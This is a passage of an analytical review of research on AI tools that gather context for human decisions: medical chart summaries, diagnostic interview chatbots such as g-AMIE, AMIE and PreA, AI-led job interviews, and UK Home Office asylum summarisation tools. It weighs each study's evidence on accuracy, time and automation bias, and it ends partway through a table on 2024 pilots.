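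They answered 88.1% of the questions correctly with the record alone and 86.7% when they also had the summary. They took 10.3 and 9.5 minutes respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to establish that accuracy was the same. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores, treating each of the 60 or so questionnaires as independent, suggests that the summary could have changed accuracy by anything from a loss of five percentage points to a gain of three.

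When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. The share was 82.7% for questions about past heart procedures, but only 27.6% for whether a patient had a reason to avoid a common type of heart drug. A summary that doesn't mention such a reason may have left it out, and the physicians usually checked the record.

This affects the earlier break-even calculation, which used the same checking rate for every detail. If clinicians check most where a detail missing from the summary is most likely to be in the record, a summary can omit more without harming their answers. But these physicians had a list of questions to prompt them. On a ward, a doctor would have to think of the drug warning before noticing that the summary did not mention it.

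A much larger trial is unlikely to settle the matter, because its listed outcomes do not include the accuracy of diagnoses or the quality of treatment decisions. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* is a randomised trial of Epic's summaries with 284 outpatient clinicians. Its main outcome is how demanding clinicians find their work, and it also covers time, job satisfaction and patients' experience. According to Tundra Space's *An Evaluation of Epic EHR AI Outpatient Chart Summarization*, the trial began in February 2026 and was due to finish in May, but no results appear to have been published by early December.

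No published study appears to have deliberately removed important facts from chart summaries and measured the decisions that followed. The closest trials tested advice with planted errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious deliberate errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a similar trial in Pakistan in 2025. Medical Economics reports on a different kind of test, in which physicians missed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and 75% of them thought the drafts were safe to use.

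A trial of omissions would not need to be much bigger. Researchers could take past cases in which experts agree on the right treatment, give some doctors a full summary and others the same summary without one decisive fact, and let both groups open the record. Reliably detecting a drop in correct decisions from 80% to 70% would take about 300 decisions with each version, or somewhat more because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. Sixty doctors deciding ten cases each would supply 600. A third group working from the record alone would provide the baseline.

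The overall effect would also depend on how often real summaries leave out a decisive fact. If 5% did, a ten-point drop in accuracy in those cases would lower overall accuracy by half a point, and a small improvement in the other 95% would make up for it. The patients who lost out would mostly be those whose treatment depended on an unusual detail.

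## Chatbots that take the patient's history before the doctor decides

A chatbot that interviews patients can give the doctor new facts, much as the clinical history did for radiologists. But if the chatbot never asks about a symptom, talking to the patient may be the doctor's only way to learn of it. The risk therefore depends partly on whether the doctor still sees the patient and on what the doctor asks.

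Researchers have tried such chatbots on actors, patients at a Boston clinic and patients at two Chinese hospitals. In all three cases the chatbot also suggested diagnoses, so it is hard to tell how much of any effect came from the history.

### How g-AMIE interviews a patient

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. g-AMIE interviews a patient by text chat without giving medical advice, then passes the case to a physician who was not part of the conversation.

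The interview has three phases. The system first asks about the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history, updating a running summary before each new question. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks questions to tell them apart and revises the list as the answers come in. Finally, it gives the patient its summary, asks for corrections and invites any remaining questions.

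A separate program, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it. It rewrites any reply that contains individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE answered that it could not discuss specific possibilities. The guardrail limits only what the patient sees. The system already has a list of diagnoses, which it sends to the physician.

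The physician receives a standard four-part note covering what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses, and a plan. The physician also receives the full transcript and a draft message telling the patient what is probably wrong and what to do next. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

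Only the first half of that note is gathered context. The diagnoses, the plan and the draft message are recommendations, and the cockpit experiments suggest that wrong recommendations are riskier than wrong context. Vedadi and colleagues did not test a version without the recommendations.

### Results with actors

The researchers wrote 60 cases with known answers. An actor played each case three times, once to g-AMIE, once to a primary care physician with only a few years' experience, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians interviewed by text, were not allowed to give advice, and wrote the same kind of note. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done each interview.

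Each case came with ten "red flag" symptoms that examiners thought were important to ask about, though a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all ten. g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. g-AMIE's top diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

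The clinicians were at a disadvantage because they had no training in this kind of typed interview, and physicians are used to discussing a diagnosis as they go. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The study also had no group in which the physician who made the decision had interviewed the patient, so it compares one kind of assistant with another and doesn't show whether the reviewing physicians would have decided better after taking the history themselves.

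Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The time for full consultations comes from an earlier study. Typing is also a slow way to take a history, so the saving could be much smaller compared with an ordinary conversation in a clinic.

Independent experts also judged the reviewing physician's final decision, which few studies of AI context-gathering do. They considered it appropriate in 50.0% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 40.0% and 28.3% for the clinician groups. They thought the physician had not properly edited the message to the patient in another 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases, and lacked enough information in only 6.7%. So g-AMIE's histories were usually good enough to decide from, and most of the poor decisions arose when the physician reviewed its proposals.

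The choice of next steps was a particular weakness. g-AMIE had a large lead over the clinicians in diagnosis, but according to an automated grader, its plans included 38.5% of the steps in the answer key, only slightly more than the 32.9% and 34.1% in the clinicians' plans.

### What the physicians' edits added

The physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of 60 cases (6.7%), lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43. When clinicians wrote the notes, edits improved the diagnoses more often, in 20% of the physicians' cases and 16.7% of the other clinicians' cases.

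Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of this could be regression towards the mean. g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better, so edits had less room to improve them and more room to make them worse. The numbers are also small. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur about one time in 20. Some edits had other aims, such as shortening the note or adding a warning about when to seek urgent care, which would not improve a grade for diagnosis.

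A simpler reason to expect little from these edits is that the reviewing physicians had not spoken to or examined the patient, so they had no information about the patient that g-AMIE lacked. They could contribute only their medical knowledge, and the radiology experiment showed how easily people go wrong when they combine their own reading of evidence with a machine's reading of it. A doctor who meets the patient, by contrast, can notice that the patient is pale, is short of breath or hesitates over a question.

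The transcript did help physicians catch mistakes. In one case, g-AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right of the abdomen, then cited the absence of such pain as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A physician who read only the note would have seen a diagnosis with plausible reasoning. The researchers report that physicians consistently corrected false statements of this kind, which were about as common in the clinicians' notes as in g-AMIE's.

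### Real patients in a Boston clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with a related system, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent but non-emergency appointment at a Boston teaching hospital. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it, but never needed to. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses at the end. The doctor they were due to see received the transcript and a summary, including the list of diagnoses, but the researchers withheld AMIE's treatment plan.

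Ninety-eight of the patients went to their appointments. Eight weeks later, three internal medicine specialists worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the hospital record, without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis for 88 patients (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three for 75% and at the top for 56%.

The specialists had not seen AMIE's list, but the treating doctors may have. If a doctor found the first item plausible and entered it in the record, the specialists may have accepted it as the final diagnosis, and AMIE's answer would then have been counted as correct because of its own influence. This could most easily have happened with the 52 patients whose diagnosis no test had confirmed. AMIE's accuracy did tend to be higher for them than for the 46 whose diagnosis rested on a test, which could reflect this influence or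 simpler illnesses. Because accuracy was high in the tested group too, the doctors' exposure to the list probably explains only a small part of the 90%.

Doctors returned surveys for only 60 of the 98 visits, so how many of them read the material is only partly known. In 16 of the 60, the doctor had no chance to look at the transcript or summary, sometimes because staff had to send it by email. A doctor is therefore known to have had the chance to use it in 44 visits, or 45% of the total. In 57% of those 44 (about 25 visits), the doctor thought AMIE's chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. In 18% they thought it had not, and in the rest they were unsure or gave no answer.

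The surveys did not establish whether those changes were improvements. In interviews, ten doctors said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what AMIE had gathered, which left time for advice and planning. The study had no control group, so it could not measure whether they ordered different tests or reached different diagnoses than they would have without AMIE. In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), two of the Google researchers involved, acknowledge that the study supports no numerical claims about AMIE's benefit over ordinary care.

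The same problem affects another of the study's results. Graders who weren't told whose work they were rating found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors', although they rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. But the doctors had their own examination, the patient's record and, in many cases, AMIE's conversation, so the comparison doesn't show how well the doctors would have done without AMIE.

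The physicians who watched the chats warned about anchoring, which means sticking too closely to the first answer one hears. Verifying the history may not prevent it. A doctor who goes through AMIE's summary with the patient will find a wrong date or pain recorded on the wrong side, but is less likely to notice a subject that AMIE never raised.

### Why the choice of questions is already a judgement

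An interviewer cannot ask everything, and both AMIE systems choose many of their questions to test diagnoses they have already generated. This is efficient, and medical schools often teach doctors to do the same, but it makes the history depend on the interviewer's early guesses about the diagnosis.

Suppose a patient reports discomfort in the chest. The chatbot puts the chance of heartburn at 60%, a strained muscle at 38% and a blood clot in the lung at 2%. It has time for one more question. It could ask:

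- whether the discomfort comes on after meals, which is true of 80% of people with heartburn and 10% of the others
- whether the patient has recently taken a long flight, which is true of 50% of people with a clot and 5% of the others.

These figures are invented, but we can use them to compare the two questions by mutual information, the measure introduced earlier for summaries. On average, the answer about meals would remove about 0.38 bits of uncertainty about the diagnosis, and the answer about flights about 0.02. A chatbot designed to reduce that uncertainty as much as possible should ask about meals.

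A doctor in the room might notice that the patient is breathing fast and put the chance of a clot at 20%. The question about flights would then be about seven times as informative. The doctor might also ask it while still thinking a clot unlikely, because missing one can be fatal. Choosing the question therefore requires judging how likely each illness is and how bad it would be to miss it, and the final decision depends on the same judgements.

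AMIE's language model uses its current list of diagnoses to write the next question, instead of carrying out this calculation. The effect is similar, because an illness that is not on the list gets little attention. The doctor then receives a detailed history about meals, which looks like careful evidence for heartburn. If the summary does not mention flights, the doctor can't tell whether the patient said no or the chatbot never asked.

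The Boston study offers some evidence that this can happen. Brodeur and colleagues traced how AMIE's list of diagnoses changed during each conversation. In conversations that ended with a correct list, the list was usually good from the start and improved as AMIE asked more questions. In the others, further questions did not improve it. Some of this pattern would appear anyway because the conversations were sorted by how they ended. However, AMIE also grew more certain in both groups, so its growing certainty was not a reliable sign that its list was correct.

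Human interviewers have the same weakness. Brodeur and colleagues compare AMIE's behaviour to premature closure, a doctor's tendency to settle on a diagnosis and stop looking. Testing hypotheses did not make g-AMIE's histories narrower than the clinicians', since it asked about more red flags than they did. It probably helped that the system began with broad questions and ended by inviting the patient to add anything it had missed.

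A doctor who decides not to ask about recent flights knows the question was left out, has at least considered a blood clot, and can return to it if a test result looks odd. A doctor who reads a chatbot's history relies on the chatbot's choice of questions without knowing what it left out, as does an employer when an AI system interviews job applicants. Separating what the patient denied from what nobody asked would partly remedy this, but it would also lengthen the note, and g-AMIE's notes were already much longer than the clinicians'.

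### Influence through the patient

A chatbot can also affect the decision without sending the doctor anything. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Before their appointment, randomly selected patients were given access to a chatbot that invited them to describe their symptoms and gave them personalised guidance. The doctor received no report from it.

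The chatbot was more cautious about medication than about diagnostic tests. It attached warnings to about 70% of its general mentions of medication and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but when it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without reservations 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' efforts to avoid legal liability, since recommending a drug is riskier for a company than recommending a test.

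Doctors' decisions changed in the same direction. Among patients with access to the chatbot, the share who received any prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of these patients used the chatbot. If the whole effect came from them, using it cut their chance of a prescription by about 27 points and raised their chance of a test by about 16. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input.

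It is unclear whether patients were better off. Some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, since overuse of antibiotics and traditional medicines is well documented, but others may have been needed. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but the difference was only marginally significant.

The experiment is some of the best evidence that a conversation before the visit can change what a doctor does. It also shows that removing the diagnosis from the doctor's note would not make a chatbot neutral if the patient has already heard the diagnosis. In Boston, AMIE's suggestions could reach the doctor both directly and through the patient. The guardrail in g-AMIE kept suggestions from the patient but still let them reach the doctor directly.

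### Shorter consultations in two Chinese hospitals

The largest trial of a chatbot that reports to the doctor took place at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or see a specialist as usual. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields. Many patients in China see a hospital specialist without a referral, so the specialist may know almost nothing about them in advance.

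PreA asked about the patient's symptoms and history in about nine exchanges. It then wrote a report with one to three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and suggestions for tests and treatment. The specialist read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation.

Average consultation time fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14 among patients who used PreA alone, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients who had help from staff saw almost the same reduction. The published figures also allow a fuller count of the time involved:

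| Average minutes per patient | Usual care | PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patient uses the chatbot | 0 | 3.51 |
| Doctor reads the report | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Consultation | 4.41 | 3.14 |
| Doctor's total | 4.48 | 3.39 |
| Patient's total | 4.41 | 6.65 |

The doctor spent about 24% less time, including reading time. The patient spent about two minutes more, but might otherwise have spent them waiting.

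In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a commentary on the trial, Basu (2026) regards the shorter consultations as the trial's most reliable main result because the times came from computer records. He doubts that shorter is better when a consultation lasts only four minutes to begin with. The trial cannot show whether the specialists decided as well in three minutes as in four, because it did not compare doctors' diagnoses with a reference standard or track repeat visits or harm to patients.

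Basu also objects to the comparison. For patients in the control group, the specialist's report contained only age and sex. Doctors rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care and the control reports 1.73, but almost any history would be more helpful than age and sex alone. The control fairly reflected usual care at these hospitals, but the benefit may have come from having a history at all. A trial that gave control patients a paper questionnaire in the waiting room would show how much the AI system added.

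The time saved may not have gone into better decisions either. Doctors in the trial saw an average of 28.5 patients per shift, versus 24.8 for similar doctors outside it. This comparison was not randomised, and doctors had some control over their pace. But if the figures are right, hospitals used at least some of the time to treat more people. That helps where queues are long, but doctors can't also use that time to check what the chatbot wrote.

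### A test for automation bias

Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were adopting PreA's conclusions without thinking. They took 876 of the doctors' own clinical notes, about two-thirds of them on patients who had used PreA, and trained a program to tell those notes from the rest. If doctors had been copying from PreA's reports, the program should have found a difference.

It found none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it identified with how often it was right when it labelled a note as PreA, was 0.57 out of 1, about what flipping a coin would give with this mix of notes. The number of diagnoses, tests and treatments per patient did not differ significantly either. The researchers called this compelling evidence that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's content.

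The evidence is weaker than that, partly because doctors saw the report on the patient's phone so that they could not paste it into their notes, which removed the most detectable form of copying. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis will also write an ordinary note about it in their own words. If PreA had swayed one diagnosis in 20 across 24 specialties, towards a different illness each time, the notes would have no shared feature for the program to find. Basu argues more generally that failing to detect a difference is a poor substitute for recording when doctors accepted, changed or rejected the chatbot's diagnoses.

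Other results from the trial suggest that doctors did use PreA's conclusions. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said PreA was useful for their decisions. Of those 72, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of the most valuable features, while fewer named the history. Doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, enough to read perhaps 60 words of English, so many may have looked mainly at the suggested diagnoses.

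Where the specialist's note allowed a comparison, it agreed with PreA's report more than 90% of the time. This could mean the chatbot was usually right, that it had persuaded the doctor, or both. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having PreA interview the control patients too and withholding those reports from the doctors. If doctors agreed with the chatbot more often when they could see its report, the difference would measure its influence. An independent diagnosis for each patient would then show whether that influence was good or bad.

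### Comparing a summary with a summary plus diagnosis

More recent research has not filled this gap. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Tan, Thompson and colleagues randomly assigned 5,960 American adults to either a basic chatbot or one of two versions of a Google chatbot designed to prepare them for an appointment. Most never used their assigned chatbot, and the analysis covered 802 people. People who used the specialised versions felt better prepared, and clinicians rated their conversations more comprehensive. The study did not measure what the patients' own doctors decided.

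A small trial in China was designed to test directly how AI intake affects the doctor's decision. According to its registration, *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics* (Chitla, Cui and Li, 2026), patients at specialist clinics answer questions on a tablet before seeing the doctor. For one group, an AI system turns the answers into a summary of the complaint, history and earlier tests. For a second, it also drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan. A third group has the clinic's usual intake. Doctors can use, edit or discard the AI's text.

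The other studies lack this comparison. Both AI groups use the same tablet interview, so comparing them would show whether the proposed diagnosis and plan help or hurt. Comparing the summary group with the usual intake would show whether AI context-gathering alone affects the decision. The main outcomes are consultation time, how much doctors rely on the draft, and whether their final diagnosis matches an expert's.

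The trial was due to end in April 2026, but no results appear to have been published by early December. About 50 visits were planned for each group. If doctors normally make the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, a trial that size could reliably detect a fall to about 55%, but would probably miss a fall to 70%. The result will also depend on what the expert sees. An expert who works only from the tablet answers would miss anything those answers left out, and could mark a doctor wrong for finding something the tablet questions didn't cover.

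## AI job interviews with human hiring decisions

Employers learn within weeks whether a new employee turned up and stayed, whereas a doctor may not learn for months whether a decision was right. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) used this early feedback to track whether people hired after AI-led interviews started and stayed in the job. Like medical chatbots, the AI system collected new information rather than summarizing an existing record. Recruiters then worked from the full recording and transcript, so they didn't depend on a summary that might omit something.

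The partner firm, PSG Global Solutions, recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, it randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications. About 60% went to an AI voice interviewer called Anna, 20% went to a human recruiter, and the remaining applicants could choose between the two. Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics, such as commuting, salary and work history, and allowed follow-up questions. Anna told applicants that it was an AI system and that a human would make the decision. Applicants then took a language and analytical test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the scores before deciding whether to offer a job.

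When a human did the interview, that same recruiter also made the hiring decision. The experiment therefore compares professionals who gathered the information themselves with professionals who had an AI gather it. The studies of medical chatbots lacked this comparison.

### Offers, job starts and retention

Most of the firm's recruiters expected AI interviews to be of lower quality, and about half expected the people hired through them to leave sooner. The results were better than they predicted:

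| Share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +1.0 (0.5 to 1.6) |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +1.0 (0.5 to 1.4) |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +0.8 (0.4 to 1.2) |

In relative terms, offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%. The confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors, are wider if decisions by the same recruiter tend to be similar, but they still exclude zero.

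For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers than human interviews did, and eight more people in work a month later. In the AI group, 55.6% of offers led to at least a month's work, compared with 53.1% in the human group. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the additional offers were worse. If recruiters had only lowered their standards, the extra offers would probably have gone to weaker applicants, and a smaller share of them would have lasted.

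In the paper, people interviewed by AI who accepted an offer were 6% more likely to last 30 days in the job, but many people who accepted never started. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* applies the 6% to people who had started, but 82% of starters in each group lasted a month. So AI interviews did not help recruiters find people who stayed longer once in the job, at least over that period. The gains came earlier, as recruiters made more offers and a larger share of the people who accepted turned up and got through checks and training.

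The latest version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* that the retention advantage lasts up to four months. After the experiment, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

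### What the AI interviewer did differently

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains mainly to consistency. Recruiters get tired, run short of time and stray from the interview guide, so two similar applicants can have quite different interviews. An AI interviewer covers the topics more evenly while still responding to each person's answers, a combination the researchers call "controlled variance".

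To test this, the researchers used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to count the topics in each transcript and classify how each interview went. A topic counted only if the interviewer raised it and the applicant gave a substantive reply.

| Share of interview transcripts | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Covered at least ten of the 14 topics | 25% | 50% |
| Full interview with a natural ending and at least eight topics | 39% | 42% |
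| Ended because the applicant did not meet a requirement | 25% | 7% |
| Ended because the applicant would not talk to an AI system | – | 5% |
| Failed because of a fault in the AI system | – | 7% |

Human recruiters covered fewer topics partly because they stopped when they learned that an applicant lived too far away or had conflicting study plans. Some of the extra information the AI system collected may therefore have been useless, since a recruiter with a good reason to reject someone doesn't need to know their salary expectations. But a recruiter who ends an interview early has in effect made the decision, perhaps too hastily, while after an AI interview the recruiter could look at everything before deciding.

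Jabarian and Henkel also measured how applicants spoke. In human-led interviews, recruiters made more offers to applicants who had more exchanges with the interviewer, and fewer to those who often said "okay" or "mhm" or asked many questions. AI interviews had more exchanges and fewer of these acknowledgements and questions. They conclude that the AI system drew out more information relevant to hiring. But they judge relevance by what recruiters reward, which may not be what makes someone good at the job. The firm's scoring guide lists asking relevant questions as a sign of a strong applicant, and asking about night shifts may keep an applicant from accepting a job they would soon leave.

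The transcript comparison is also much weaker evidence than the main results, which count every applicant in both groups. The sample sizes in the paper's tables imply that it used about 1,900 transcripts from the human group (14% of its applications) and about 27,000 from the AI group (68%), so the recorded human interviews may not have been typical.

Better information may not be the only reason for those results. Anna was available at any hour, so it may also have reached more people. Jabarian and Henkel had planned to report whether each interview was completed, but they classified the transcripts instead, and transcripts cannot show how many applicants were never interviewed. Wider reach is probably not the whole explanation, though, because among people who applied in person at the firm's offices, recruiters scored about the same share of both groups and still gave higher scores to those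 interviewed by AI.

### How recruiters judged interviews they had not conducted

Those scores were higher because recruiters rated fewer applicants poor. They gave the lowest of three scores to 28% of the walk-in applicants they had interviewed themselves and 15% of those interviewed by AI. The share with the top score was nearly the same in both groups.

Recruiters also relied less on the interview score when AI conducted the interview. With test results held constant, an interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points in the human group and 4.4 points in the AI group. For a language test score one standard deviation higher, the increase was 10.8 points in the human group and 13.6 points in the AI group. The shift away from the interview was smaller after adjusting for differences such as the recruiter and the job, and the shift towards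 the language test was not statistically significant when the analysis included remote applicants.

Recruiters may have been sensible to give the test more weight, since it was separate evidence that could contradict the impression from the interview. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from this change in how they decided, even if the AI interviews were no more informative than their own.

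In the human group, the same recruiter interviewed and judged the applicant, while in the AI group, the recruiter judged an interview conducted by the AI. The gain may therefore have come from using AI or from separating the interview from the decision. A recruiter who listens to a recording doesn't have to think of the next question, and may be less swayed by rapport with the applicant. Another group, in which recruiters judged interviews conducted by a colleague, could have helped to separate these explanations.

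Recruiters took longer to decide when an AI had conducted the interview. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median was 6.7 days, compared with 2.6 days when the recruiter had conducted it. AI interviews happened slightly sooner, but the time from application to first day was still 22 days instead of 19, a difference of borderline significance. The researchers estimated that an AI interview cost between $1.30 and $3.03, compared with $2.48 for a human one in the Philippines. The estimate doesn't include any extra time recruiters spent reviewing a conversation they had not heard before.

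### Applicants' choices and complaints

When applicants could choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI interviewer. Jabarian puts the figures at 80% for women and 76% for men in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025). Convenience probably explains much of this preference. According to the web page offering the choice, applicants could schedule an AI interview whenever they liked but would have to fit a human interview around the recruiter's availability. Applicants at the firm's offices, who could often see a recruiter on the spot, chose AI less often than remote applicants (69% versus 82%).

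Applicants who chose an AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 for language. Because the two groups differed before their interviews, an employer that offers the choice should be careful about comparing their results.

Applicants assigned to AI and human interviewers were about equally likely to recommend the firm, but those in the AI group found the conversation less natural, and some complained that the system misunderstood them. In the AI group, 3.3% reported feeling discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human group. The size of this difference is uncertain because only 14% of the people invited to the survey completed it, and the 6.0% is based on about 20 reports.

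The survey also covered only people who had applied, so it could not detect the problem that Cawley describes in *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews* (2026). People who already have a job can avoid an employer whose interviews they dislike, and no experiment on existing applicants will count them. *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,832 job seekers by the hiring software company Greenhouse, in which people accepted AI interviews provided there was human review and clear rules. PSG's applicants were promised human review from the start.

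### AI interviews for technical jobs

*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested AI interviews for junior technical jobs on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Some recruiters saw the resulting report, and others saw only the résumé and an automated score based on it. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which recruiter had chosen each one. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

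This result is encouraging for skilled work, but the study tested something different from the Philippine experiment. The report rated each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gave an overall score out of 100. It also linked to the video and transcript, but recruiters seldom opened them, so they mostly used the system's assessment, which is closer to a recommendation than to gathered context. The recruiters without the report had no interview to draw on, so the result shows that an AI interview adds to a résumé. A recruiter who had conducted the same interview might have chosen as well or better.

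In a second experiment, the interviews revealed exaggeration. About 21% of the people who completed one had listed a required skill on their résumé, but the system rated them "Not Familiar" with it. A human expert who checked 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the system's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. This agreement is less impressive if most candidates show at least some proficiency in most skills, because a rater who passed everyone would also agree with the expert most of the time.

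The AI report seemed to help most for junior jobs, where résumés offered the least information. The researchers trained models on past candidates to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often each model ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. Adding the AI report raised this rate from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for more senior ones, where employers can already learn a lot from a candidate's work history.

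In the second experiment, 34,493 people applied for one junior job, and the researchers randomly chose which of them had to complete an AI interview. About 75% of those invited did not complete it. Finalists from this group passed 20 percentage points more often than the other finalists, but the 95% interval, from −3 to 43, includes zero. The applicants who completed the interview may also have been more motivated, so the gain could reflect who stayed in the process as well as what recruiters learned about them.

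Strong applicants sometimes drop out too. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), as described by Aka and colleagues, reports an experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI system would assess cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%, with the largest effects among women and the best-qualified applicants. In the Philippines, where applicants chose between a live interview with an AI and one with a person, and a human judged both, women were slightly more likely than men to choose the AI. Knowing that a person will make the decision may matter to applicants as much as who asks the questions.

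### Whether applicants exaggerate more to an AI system

Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, describes research by Akshat Lakhiwal and colleagues on interviews in which applicants record answers to set questions. Applicants exaggerated more when they expected an AI system, rather than a human, to evaluate the video. The AI tool scored applicants who exaggerated as highly as those who described the same qualifications honestly. Human evaluators who watched the videos seemed to notice the exaggeration and gave lower scores for it.

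Explaining what the system would look for brought exaggeration back to the level seen with human evaluators. Anna's assurance that a recruiter would make the decision may have had a similar effect, though nobody has tested this. The finding is reassuring when people review the original interview, but less so when recruiters read only a score or a short report, because the evidence of exaggeration may be in a recording they never open.

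### How far the Philippine result reaches

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents (2026)*, a review of AI recruitment systems, calls the outcome evidence from Jabarian and Henkel's experiment unusually direct. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment by early December 2026, and its conditions favoured AI context-gathering in several ways.

The firm had already decided what to ask, whereas the medical chatbots chose many of their own questions. Many of the topics in Anna's guide called for a simple answer about location, salary or start date. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that AI systems were less likely to do well in more sophisticated conversations needed for senior jobs. The experiment is strong evidence that an AI system can work through a good list of questions, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the questions itself.

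Mistakes also did relatively little harm, because the firm had a steady supply of applicants and vacancies, call centres expect many new employees to leave, and a rejected applicant could try another recruiter the same week. In that setting, eight more successful hires per 1,000 applicants can justify a few extra bad ones, and the average result is a reasonable guide to whether the process works. It is a poorer guide where one wrong refusal can do lasting harm. Even in this experiment, 7% of the AI transcripts recorded a technical failure, and an applicant whose interview broke down may have missed out on the job because of it.

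## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

A wrong refusal of asylum can return someone to a country where they face prison, torture or death. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, now gives caseworkers two AI tools for preparing these decisions. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, and the Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises official information about the claimant's country. Neither tool recommends a decision, so they are closer to pure context-gathering than the medical chatbots, which also suggested diagnoses.

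### What the caseworker sees

Caseworkers use the short summary to learn about a claim or refresh their memory of it, while the full transcript stays in the file. To keep the Home Office pilot technically simple, the designers left out references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. A caseworker who doubted a statement therefore had to search the transcript for its source.

The policy tool works like a chatbot. A caseworker types a question, and the tool answers from the department's country policy notes and past replies to requests for country information. It gives references, and caseworkers must also open the full document. Its mistakes could spread further than those of the summary tool, because a bad interview summary affects one claimant, while a wrong answer about a country could recur in every claim that raises the same question.

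The Home Office developed both tools with a company called Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). The group also says the tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and it has obtained many of the documents about the tools.

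### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two of its decision-making units, comparing caseworkers who had the tool with others who did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
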